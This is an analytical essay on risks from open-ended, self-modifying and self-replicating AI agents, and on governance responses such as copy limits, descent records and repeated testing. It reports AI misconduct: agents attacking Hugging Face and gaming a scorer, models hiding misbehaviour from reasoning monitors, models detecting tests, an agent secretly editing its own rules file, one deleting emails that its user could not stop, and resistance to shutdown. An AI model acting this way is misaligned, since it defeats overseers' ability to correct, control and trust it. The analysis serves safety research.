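The frozen-copy test is probably the easiest to run, since developers can save early versions of an agent. If a customer-service agent starts granting unreasonable refunds, developers can give the same request to a copy with an empty memory. The test is less informative when the early copy lacks the skills to misbehave. For example, if the copy cannot hack a server, developers can't infer anything about its goals from its failure to do so.

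Thorstad doubts that misspecified or misgeneralised goals would be bad enough to cause a catastrophe, because language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. But a model can recognise that an action is off limits and still take it, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

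### Power-seeking from goals and from survival

Boudry quotes computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of instrumental convergence: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a mathematical version, in which most goals, in a certain sense, favour keeping options open. As an invented example, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose later among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes in random order, there is a three-in-four chance that reaching the top-ranked outcome requires staying on.

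Thorstad objects that even if power would help with many goals, this is far from showing that AI will disempower humanity. Most agents may still not pursue power, and they are even less likely to pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

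In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that instrumental convergence is partly true but may predict little, because it isn't always possible to tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing its ultimate goals. The idea is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

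Natural selection could lead to similar behaviour without any goals, because it favours systems that are hard to remove. Hendrycks calls this "fitness convergence" and points out that it need not favour power or self-preservation. An agent that hoards resources may spread less than one that gives them to its offspring, and an agent may spread its information best by sacrificing itself for similar agents. A machine that tried to turn the world into paperclips, a standard example in arguments about dangerous goals, would do badly against competitors that didn't pursue that goal.

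The two accounts differ most over systems without stable goals. Boudry thinks all current AI is like this. A language model does nothing until someone gives it a task, and a single product may consist of dozens of models that each run only briefly. A commenter on Boudry's essay replied that agents already pursue goals for short periods, and that these periods are getting longer. Longer tasks require an agent to keep a goal for longer, but a goal that ends with the task is very different from a lasting drive.

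Selection cannot act on a single system that nobody copies, but the system may still have a reason to avoid shutdown if it has a lasting goal.

Researchers could separate instrumental convergence from selection as causes of resistance to shutdown by comparing two groups of agents. They would give the first group varied, lasting goals and copy none of the agents. They would give the second group only short tasks and copy the agents that were hardest to switch off. Resistance in the first group would support instrumental convergence, and a rise in resistance over generations in the second would support selection. The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues resembled the second group, but it selected for cheap or accurate arithmetic, not for resistance to shutdown.

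The difference affects which safeguards would work. Giving systems harmless goals offers little protection if people keep copying the ones that are hardest to remove, and limiting copying doesn't address the danger from a single system with a dangerous goal. The argument from selection also has a gap like the one Thorstad finds in the argument from instrumental convergence. Even if a trait helps systems spread, it may not keep growing until people lose control.

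### Human evolution as an analogy for training

Researchers also use human evolution as a precedent for what training might do. Evolution rewarded reproduction and produced people who mostly want other things, so training might also produce goals that differ from what it rewards. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes a second version of the analogy, which is about speed. Supporters of this version argue that evolution slowly built human brains, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them. They think training might similarly create something inside an AI system that improves much faster than training can improve it. They call the resulting leap in ability a "sharp left turn".

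The comparison of goals holds up fairly well, because it requires only that rewarding results does not fully determine what a learner comes to want. The agent that collected keys shows this in a machine. But human history is a poor guide to how far a machine's goals will differ from what was rewarded. *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that evolution never selects values directly, because it selects genomes, which build brains, which then learn values. Culture also shapes what people want.

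More selection would not necessarily close the gap either. *Scheming AIs* describes a hypothetical in which human technology stays at its current level while evolution continues for vastly longer. People might come to value their genetic success for its own sake, value something close to it, such as having as many children as possible, or pursue it only as a means to power for other ends. An AI developer who selected agents by their behaviour could have trouble telling three such motives apart, since agents with any of them would perform well.

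The comparison of speed is weaker. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that human abilities took off for reasons specific to evolution. A generation of animals goes through many billions of learning steps, while evolution only slightly changes the balance of traits. What the animals learn is lost when they die. Humans kept much more of what they learned once they could pass it on through culture. Training already retains what a model learns, so it has no comparable loss to eliminate.

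Some critics reply that many animals pass on information without genes, for instance by teaching their young, so culture is less likely to have been such a large untapped advantage. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects more generally that explaining one jump in human history does not make evolution useless as evidence about AI. In the comments, Pope answers that two cases may look alike but have such different causes that one provides no evidence about the other.

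Pope thinks training also gives developers much more control over the result than evolution would, even if they have no idea how the model works inside. This is because training usually calculates how to adjust each number in a model to reduce its errors, whereas evolution tries variants and keeps those that do well.

These are good objections to comparing evolution with ordinary training, but they apply less to some of the systems that worry people about open-endedness. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, generates variants of its agents' code and keeps those that work. A language model with fixed weights also forgets what it learned in a session unless something saves it. Letting agents pass memories to their successors would therefore resemble the change that Pope credits for humanity's rise. The benefit would probably be smaller, because developers can already collect records of many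 sessions and train a new model on them.

### When the target itself changes

Researchers usually describe recursive self-improvement as a system getting better at a fixed goal. An agent with a stable goal has a reason to protect it, since a successor with a different goal would work towards something else. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a fixed target, because its agents cannot change the benchmarks used to score them. The developers of such a system should worry about whether the target is right and how quickly the scores rise, but not about whether the target has changed.

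An agent that edits its own instructions can change what it counts as success. Sheth and colleagues report that OpenClaw users can now install "Self-Evolve" skills, which let an agent alter its configuration, prompts and memory without asking for confirmation.

Minai (2025) argues in *Position Paper* that any generally intelligent agent will need a good deal of freedom to be useful. Even a robot waiter would have to deal with surprises, set goals for itself and keep learning, or it would constantly need instructions. Over a long life, it might dilute or deliberately erase its "factory settings" for good behaviour. Minai therefore thinks people should aim for "bounded alignment", meaning that an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

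Minai's argument relies on a comparison with humans and other animals and does not establish how quickly such settings would erode. A waiter can learn a new menu without acquiring new values, so lifelong learning changes an agent's target only if it can alter the agent's goals as well as its skills.

If the target does change, reviewers may fail to notice because each step is small. Suppose every revision of an agent's instructions preserves 99% of the previous standard, and a reviewer approves any revision that preserves at least 98%. The reviewer would approve every revision, but if the losses compound, only about 37% of the original standard would remain after 100 revisions. A reviewer who applied the same 98% threshold to the original standard would reject the third revision.

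But some standards should change, so a difference from the original is not always a fault. It helps to score the first and latest agents by both the original and current standards, as in the table. If the latest agent scores higher by both, it has improved at the original task. If it scores higher only by the current standard, the goal has changed. If the agent has improved by the original standard but people dislike the results, that standard was probably wrong from the start.

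Real cases can be hard to classify. The attack on Hugging Face looks like open-ended growth because the agents kept finding new methods and new ways to divide up their work. But much of this effort was aimed at getting past the scorer, so it is unclear whether their target ever changed.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment can happen without power-seeking or changing goals. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well partly because these systems depend on people. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. For example, governments have had reason to educate their citizens because they rely on them for labour, taxes and military service. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending equals about 70%, so the economy consists largely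 of people making things for one another.

If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that grew wealthy from AI could also use that wealth to influence politics, making it harder for people to protect their economic position through the state. In a milder outcome, people remain rich but make few of the important decisions. In a worse one, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

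A sufficiently capable AI model could displace workers as more companies adopted it, even if the model never changed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Even that progress would not require open-ended systems, since it could come from engineers building better tools for fixed purposes.

The concern about open-ended growth adds more when applied to culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as variants that compete to spread. An ideology that ruins its followers has so far tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems could create ideas and spread them among themselves, a destructive ideology might no longer need human followers, and new variants could appear faster than people learned to resist them.

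"Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, may be an early example of a personality spreading from one AI model to others. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, some of which could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that it did little harm. Sydney also spread because people were interested in it, so it is weak evidence that ideas can spread without human help.

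*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when AI's dependence on people would favour AI systems that help them. In the model, AI systems can either use some of their resources to help people or use them all to copy themselves. Systems in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them at once. People may then restore the helpful systems first.

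As an invented example, suppose that in a normal generation each helpful system leaves 1.6 copies and each selfish one leaves 2. One generation in ten, on average, suffers a failure, after which people restore all the helpful systems and none of the others. If a share $f$ of the lineage is helpful, its long-run growth rate on a logarithmic scale is

$$0.9\ln(2-0.4f)+0.1\ln f,$$

which is highest at $f=0.5$. Selection therefore favours a lineage in which half the systems help people, even though helping costs them copies in normal times. If selfish systems became able to restore half their number without people, the best share would fall to zero.

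The model supports the concern that people lose protection when AI stops needing them, but it also shows that being needed is not enough to protect them. If people restored all systems equally, helping would only put a system at a disadvantage, so people need to favour the helpful ones. Too few people may try to identify those systems, because doing so takes effort and people who make no effort still share the benefits. Lo and Zhao also find that selection may preserve some helpful behaviour but too little for humans to survive. The model is simplified, however, and it is an open question whether real AI systems will compete and recover in this way.

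### Are the risks different in kind?

Sheth and colleagues argue that the risks of open-ended AI "differ qualitatively" from those of static models. They say conventional safety work typically evaluates a fairly static model with a fixed objective, either once or periodically. If a system keeps changing, they argue, safety becomes a property of the whole process, so testers have to examine that process instead of one version, and oversight and constraints have to change along with the system. They also suggest limiting how much successive artifacts can differ or grow in complexity, so that reviewers can keep up.

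The opposing argument is that continual monitoring, retesting and existing work on alignment already deal with this concern, so a new category adds little. Nobody prominent seems to have made this argument in full, and Sheth and colleagues do not include it among the objections they answer. Boudry comes closest when he describes one kind of evolved manipulation as an extension of "familiar worries about addiction and reward hacking", but he is discussing AI that people breed to appeal to human tastes, not continual change in general.

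One could argue that established AI safety topics already cover this concern. An agent that has changed is a new version, and developers already know how to retest software after an update. If an agent changes every day but its tests take a week, developers can make it adopt its changes in weekly batches. Monitoring can catch problems that the tests miss, much as regulators keep tracking a drug's side effects after approving it. If the agent's goals drift, that is an alignment failure, which researchers already want to prevent.

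Many of the remedies that Sheth and colleagues propose extend existing methods, which gives this argument some support. The remedies include written principles for models to follow, limits on exploration, and lightweight monitors that refer suspicious cases to more resource-intensive ones. Sheth and colleagues also place systems on a continuum from static to fully open-ended, which suggests that the risks differ at least partly in degree.

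The argument works well for agents that change in separate steps under a developer's control, but less well for an agent with a lasting memory, which may change a little in every conversation. A retest after 50 conversations might have found nothing wrong with Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent, which became unsafe only after about 60. The developer could have new memories tested before the agent uses them, but this would make the memory much less useful.

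Repeated testing can also select for faults that the tests cannot detect. In Lo and Zhao's model, penalties produce real compliance only if they are strong enough to discourage selfish behaviour but not so strong that evasion becomes more advantageous than compliance. They cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide it. Ordinary training can therefore cause this problem too, but a system that keeps changing and being tested after release has more opportunities to develop it.

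Sheth and colleagues are right that testing one version at a time may not be enough. Developers therefore have reason to seek guarantees that cover future changes, but they don't need a new theory of why AI goes wrong. For example, they could let an agent rewrite any of its files except those that control its access to money and the internet, and use separate software to enforce the restriction. The limit would apply even to versions that nobody had tested, as long as the software worked and the agent could not persuade a person or another agent to act for it.

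## How much priority does the problem get, and how much does it merit?

In May 2026 more than 100 researchers, AI developers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on which problems in AI safety most need research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the group's results and sorts the work into four areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems in use, and helping society withstand failures.

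Open-ended growth and natural selection have no section of their own, but several of their ingredients appear under other headings. Under loss of control, Casper and Mindermann list abilities that researchers can already test for in AI systems, such as copying themselves without help, resisting shutdown and improving their own scaffold (the code around the model). They stress that the results concern separate abilities and do not show that any current system could escape human control. Groups of agents come up under design, testing, and the standards and institutions that agents will need. Recursive self-improvement comes up under monitoring how AI companies use their own models internally.

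In one passage, Casper and Mindermann raise a concern close to that of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They point to projects such as Conway and Moltbook, where agents act with great independence and have even earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. They report "credible fears" that some AI systems may soon become invasive species in cyberspace, and call preparing guardrails against this a pressing priority. But an invasive species can do great damage by spreading, whether or not it evolves. The guardrails would limit how far agents spread, which is a separate question from how selection might change them afterwards.

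The group gives most weight to other developments: growing misuse of AI, powerful models whose weights anyone can download, and AI that resists oversight. Hendrycks, who made the best-known argument from natural selection, is among the contributors, so at least one contributor knew about the subject despite its low profile. Not all the contributors agreed on how to rank the topics.

### Is the problem neglected?

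Müller and colleagues think people debating AI safety have underappreciated the possibility that AI will evolve. Sheth and colleagues call research on the safety of open-ended systems "under-explored" and urge funders to dedicate money to it, but they name no programme that already does. Casper and Mindermann give no sums of money for their priorities either. Without spending figures, the case that the problem is neglected depends on which topics researchers work on.

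Many researchers already work on self-copying, shutdown and groups of agents. Few seem to study how these fit together, particularly whether the changes agents make to themselves persist, and whether some get copied more than others and so alter a whole population. Rana and Singh find the same gap in regulation. They say rules such as the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST focus on matters such as intended use, capability, human oversight and monitoring after release. They consider such rules necessary, but not enough to detect when a system that developers occasionally update has become a population of lasting, changeable agents.

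Their example is Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one unbroken run, and can combine these revisions with updates to the model. They also think the gap changes what a test for deception means, because deceptive variants that persist and recombine could spread from one deployment to another, while a deceptive agent that nobody copies is a local problem.

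This is a good argument that something is missing, but the gap is fairly narrow. The test of whether an agent can copy itself to another computer is the same whether or not the copies will vary. Work on ingredients such as self-copying therefore already helps with the evolutionary problem, and the neglected part is mostly the study of populations over many generations.

### How large is the danger, and how soon?

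Szathmáry warns in the press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that evolvable AI could "replace or at least dominate humans". If he is right, few problems are larger. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* adds that people and AI systems already use the same energy and computing power, so the danger might arise before AI reaches human level.

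However, the worst outcome requires an AI system to escape, keep copying itself while people try to stop it, pass on variations, evolve in a harmful direction, and then overcome any remaining defences. If each step has a 30% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five is about 0.2%. At 60% each, it is about 8%. Nobody knows the true figures, and moderate disagreements about each step can change the total more than thirtyfold.

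Evolution under human control needs fewer steps, since nothing has to escape, but the harm would probably be smaller. Müller and his co-authors themselves recognise, according to Stuff, that catastrophe is less likely while people keep the control a breeder has. The more likely harms, such as products that gradually become more manipulative, therefore would not justify putting this problem ahead of all others.

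Other dangers look closer. Casper and Mindermann write that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible "within months or years", and report that AI models are widely expected to cause cybersecurity disruptions within months. One could therefore object that if the next few models will decide how AI turns out, researchers should work on those models and leave slow evolutionary processes for later, when safe and capable AI could help with them.

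Evolution can be faster than the objection assumes, because its speed depends on how long a generation lasts. Suppose a variant starts as one copy in a million and leaves 10% more copies per generation than its rivals. It will make up half the population after about 145 generations. If each generation is a new model released once a year, that takes 145 years. If agents copy and revise their instructions every day, it takes about five months, and if they do so every hour, about six days. These times are only for one existing variant to take over, and a complicated new ability might need many such takeovers.

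Short timelines are therefore a good reason to postpone work on self-sufficient machines that might reshape the environment over centuries, but little reason to postpone work on agents that rewrite their instructions or build up memories, because the next few models will power those agents. Müller and colleagues say that people should speculate about timing with "restrained confidence" because AI companies disclose so little. This applies equally to predictions that evolution will be quick and predictions that it will be slow.

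### Should the worst case decide?

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration because they think the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible, which for AI includes the collapse of human society. They also find it alarming that Hendrycks and their own team, which includes a founder of the theory of major evolutionary transitions, have reached similar intuitions.

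Boudry replies that people who apply the principle count the harms of a new technology but tend to ignore the harms of going without it. He blames the principle for opposition to nuclear power, and says this opposition led to tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution. He also cites the countries that suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine.

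The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts an "anti-catastrophe principle" for risks that are truly bad and irreversible. Boudry allows a similar exception, conceding that if the alarmed experts are right about AI, no benefit would be worth the risk. But he doubts that knowledge of machine learning is enough to judge whether an AI system would have goals or interests, and wants to hear more from biologists and psychologists. This is a fair complaint about some of the debate, but a weak one against a paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher.

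His historical cases also differ from this one. Regulators could compare clots from the vaccine with clots from the disease because doctors had counted both, but nobody has a comparable figure for evolvable AI. He chose cases in which caution did harm, whereas Casper and Mindermann mention the debates over smoking and the ozone layer, in which structured analysis of uncertain harms proved crucial. They call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma" because early measures may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence can mean neglecting a risk until it is too late.

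The worst-case rule has a more basic defect, which is that it can't rank threats. Experts can also describe an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence that ends in the collapse of society. A government that planned for the worst outcome of each threat would have no way to decide which to spend money on first. It would need to know how likely each one is and how much it would cost to prevent, but uncertainty about those things led Müller and his co-authors to the rule in the first place. The older wording is more useful because it requires measures to be cost-effective.

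The two sides agree more on policy than on principle. Boudry supports the other side's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild. This ban would sacrifice little, since few useful products need to copy themselves onto strangers' computers. The argument over precaution would matter much more for a measure that ruled out many useful products, such as forbidding agents to keep memories.

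### Controlling copies and tracing descent

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his co-authors want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralised human control. It is too late for this with models whose weights are already public, because no central authority could count or recall the copies. Casper and Mindermann note that such models spread irreversibly once released, and estimate that they are only 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones.

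It is more realistic to control unreleased models and the large computers that run AI. Companies that rent out computing power are well placed to see who is using it. Researchers are also working on chips that could prove to an outsider how much computing someone is doing without revealing the details, though engineers still have to make them efficient and fit them into existing data centres. Both measures would help against criminals and help enforce international agreements, so the case for them doesn't depend on the evolutionary argument.

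Researchers have begun to measure self-copying, and Müller and colleagues cite some of these tests against Boudry. Casper and Mindermann caution that the results depend on the model, its scaffold, the task, the environment and the budget. A single success shows that copying is possible, but not whether it would continue.

A more useful measure would be the average number of new copies that each copy makes against realistic defences. If 100 copies escape and each makes 0.6 more on average, there will be about 250 in total before the outbreak dies out. If each makes 1.1, the number keeps growing. Regulators could require this average to stay well below 1 in a standard test, to allow for the possibility that copies improve.

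According to Rana and Singh, Müller and his co-authors also propose treating three kinds of model variant as genetic material: fine-tunes (models that someone has trained further), adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour) and merges (combinations of several models, like offspring with several parents). The proposal makes sense because a developer can guard an original model closely and still have no influence over the variants people actually use.

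Rana and Singh turn this into a duty for developers of high-impact agents to document the descent of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and settings. With such records, developers could measure selection directly. Suppose that 10% of a company's agents tend to ignore stop commands, and that these agents leave 1.5 copies each on average while the others leave 1. If copying is exact, their share rises to 0.15/1.05, or about 14%, in one generation. A company without records might notice the rise but could not tell whether selection had caused it or individual agents had changed as they worked, and the two causes need different remedies.

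The letter reports no trial of this idea, but parts of it exist. Casper and Mindermann describe hidden marks in a model's weights and methods for tracing which model another descends from. People can evade both, and researchers are still studying whether the marks survive further training. Some companies have also given agents verifiable identities. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment where it runs, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites.

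An identity shows which agent acted but not where its behaviour came from. Software can also create, clone and delete short-lived agents so quickly that lasting credentials are impractical, and complete family trees might be too. Records of descent are still worth keeping where the effort is reasonable. They would let a company withdraw every version that contains a security flaw, much as a batch number lets a drug maker recall a contaminated medicine.

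### Applying a checklist to OpenClaw

Rana and Singh want regulators to assess whether an AI system contains a working evolutionary loop. They ask about five properties. The answers for OpenClaw, the program that lets a language model act as its user's agent, show how the assessment might work.

| Property | What counts | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | Creating new instances without human help | Not shown. People install it, and none of the incidents reported by Sheth and colleagues involved self-copying |
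| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, tools, code or policies that persist | Yes. An agent's files persist, and its skills can pass between users through a public registry |
| Variation | Rewriting, further training, merging, new tools or self-modification | Yes. "Self-Evolve" skills let an agent change its own prompts and memory |
| Selection | Pressure from rewards, benchmarks, popularity, the market, survival or evasion | Probably. Users choose which skills to install |
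| Access to the world | Browsers, command lines, cloud computers, robots or institutions' systems | Yes. It can manage email and often has its user's permissions |

OpenClaw appears to have four of the five properties, but much ordinary open-source software has the same four. Programmers publish modified versions, users keep the ones they like, and the programs act on files and networks. Counting properties is therefore a poor way to measure danger. Rana and Singh do not say how many properties should trigger controls, or how strong each has to be.

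Their word "loop" suggests that a better test is whether a change an agent makes to itself affects how many copies of that change exist later. In OpenClaw, such a loop would most likely run through the skills. Suppose an agent writes a skill that happens to be hard to uninstall, and its user shares it. The skill could then spread through the registry without any agent reproducing. An auditor could detect this from records of downloads, versions and removals, but would miss it by looking only for self-copying agents.

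The letter also sets conditions for release. Agents must not obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and every variant must carry a revocable signature. Agents must run in isolation, with independent records of their riskiest actions. They must also pass tests of corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. These shutdown tests must be planned in advance and include unfamiliar situations. Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds, but most are yes-or-no rules, which makes them easier to check. The shutdown tests would need a pass mark, which the letter doesn't give.

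OpenClaw would probably fail several of these conditions. One agent changed the file that governs its behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks, so the change evidently did not need anyone's signature. Sheth and colleagues report that when another agent began deleting emails, its user could not stop it remotely. Huawei Cloud warns that an OpenClaw agent without isolation runs directly on its user's machine, so anyone who hijacks the agent controls the machine. Casper and Mindermann cite this warning, along with official Chinese guidance to keep complete activity logs and stop giving such agents administrator rights.

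These are all ordinary security failings that would need fixing even if AI never evolved. Isolation and limited permissions are already in use. For example, OpenAI's Codex agents run in isolated environments with network access off by default. The evolutionary argument adds one piece of advice for OpenClaw, which is to watch which skills spread and why.

### Limits on change and repeated testing

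Sheth and colleagues propose "complexity budgets", which limit how much successive artifacts may change, as a direction for research, but have not tested them. The hard part is choosing what to measure, because small changes can have large effects. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, the agents' code grew by about 1,200 lines a round, and a limit of 200 lines would have greatly slowed this growth. But a single flipped bit turned a self-sufficient program in Tierra into a parasite, and deleting one line of an agent's instructions could remove the rule that it must ask before acting.

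A budget measured in lines of code would therefore restrict large harmless changes and let small dangerous ones through. A budget measured in reviewers' hours would be better. If reviewers have 20 hours a week and each change takes two hours to understand, the system may adopt ten changes a week. Small changes to critical files would still get attention, provided the reviewers look at those files first. Software teams already limit the size of changes for similar reasons, so the idea would be useful for agents of any kind.

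Sheth and colleagues also propose keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. In simple settings, an engineer can define "close" exactly. For systems that work in language, they suggest that a language model could judge both novelty and risk. Safety would then depend on that model's judgment. Casper and Mindermann point out that companies increasingly rely on AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and that nobody has verified the overseers' alignment.

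Continual evaluation is easier to begin, because most developers of leading AI systems already monitor them after release, with varying rigour. Sheth and colleagues would also let the tests evolve with the system. They do not discuss the problem that, if both change, a lower score may mean that the system got worse or that the test got harder. Developers could avoid this confusion by keeping some questions fixed and secret.

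How often developers test an agent and how accurate the tests are both affect how much harm gets through. Suppose an agent's memory can make it unsafe at any point, developers test it after every 50 conversations, and each test has an 80% chance of catching the fault. On average, the agent will hold about 38 unsafe conversations before a test catches it. Testing every 25 conversations would halve that to about 19, while a perfect test every 50 conversations would only reduce it to 25.

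A single test of a fixed model covers all its copies, but agents with separate memories drift separately. Testing every user's agent might cost too much, but testing a random sample would cost far less. If 300 randomly chosen agents all pass a reliable test, developers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the agents have gone wrong. Sampling would detect a common problem but not a rare and catastrophic one.

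Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Casper and Mindermann recount that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, saw this so often in Claude Opus 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Repeated tests might make the problem worse, because an agent with lasting memory would have more chances to learn what a test looks like. Developers can at least delete the agent's memory of each test afterwards.

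### Rules for a moving target

*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025) draws on public health and climate policy, where governments also have to act under deep uncertainty. It proposes intervening early and in ways that can scale up, designing institutions that adapt, and setting risk thresholds that trigger a timely response. These principles would be sensible for almost any fast-moving technology, so they do not depend on AI being open-ended. They are also too general to test until someone turns them into specific rules.

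The third principle is the closest to being measurable, but calibrating a threshold usually takes experience. Health officials can compare an outbreak with many earlier ones, but there is no such record of escaped AI. Regulators could start with the copying test described above, set a cautious limit, and revise it as they learn how well the test predicts what happens outside the laboratory.

Adaptable institutions can also undermine thresholds. Casper and Mindermann report that some AI companies have revised their safety frameworks when models crossed earlier risk thresholds. A revision may reflect better evidence, or it may release a company from a promise that has become burdensome. An institution could distinguish the two by requiring companies to state in advance what evidence would justify a change, and by having someone outside the company decide whether that evidence exists.

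### How large a share does it deserve?

Open-ended growth does not currently merit a large share of the money and researchers in AI safety. Its largest potential harms are very uncertain, other dangers appear closer, and research on oversight, self-copying and agent security already addresses many parts of the problem. More research would also not remove every obstacle to the remedies. Casper and Mindermann say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. For example, a company that runs agents without isolation could improve its safety without a theory of evolution.

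A small dedicated programme looks worthwhile because some questions fall outside the established topics. Few people outside such a programme would breed agents for ability over many generations to see what else changes, or use records from a real skill registry to measure selection. Pilgrim and colleagues showed that this work can be cheap by building a small simulated market. Since so little of this research exists, the first few projects could shift opinion considerably, but the hundredth would probably add much less.

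The concern should carry more weight in decisions about release than its share of the budget suggests. Developers should not release an agent that can copy itself to other people's computers without permission, because the mistake may be impossible to undo and they give up little by avoiding it. The case for banning every agent that learns after release is much weaker. Such a ban would cover many useful products, and for most of them the evidence supports isolation, limited permissions and repeated testing instead.
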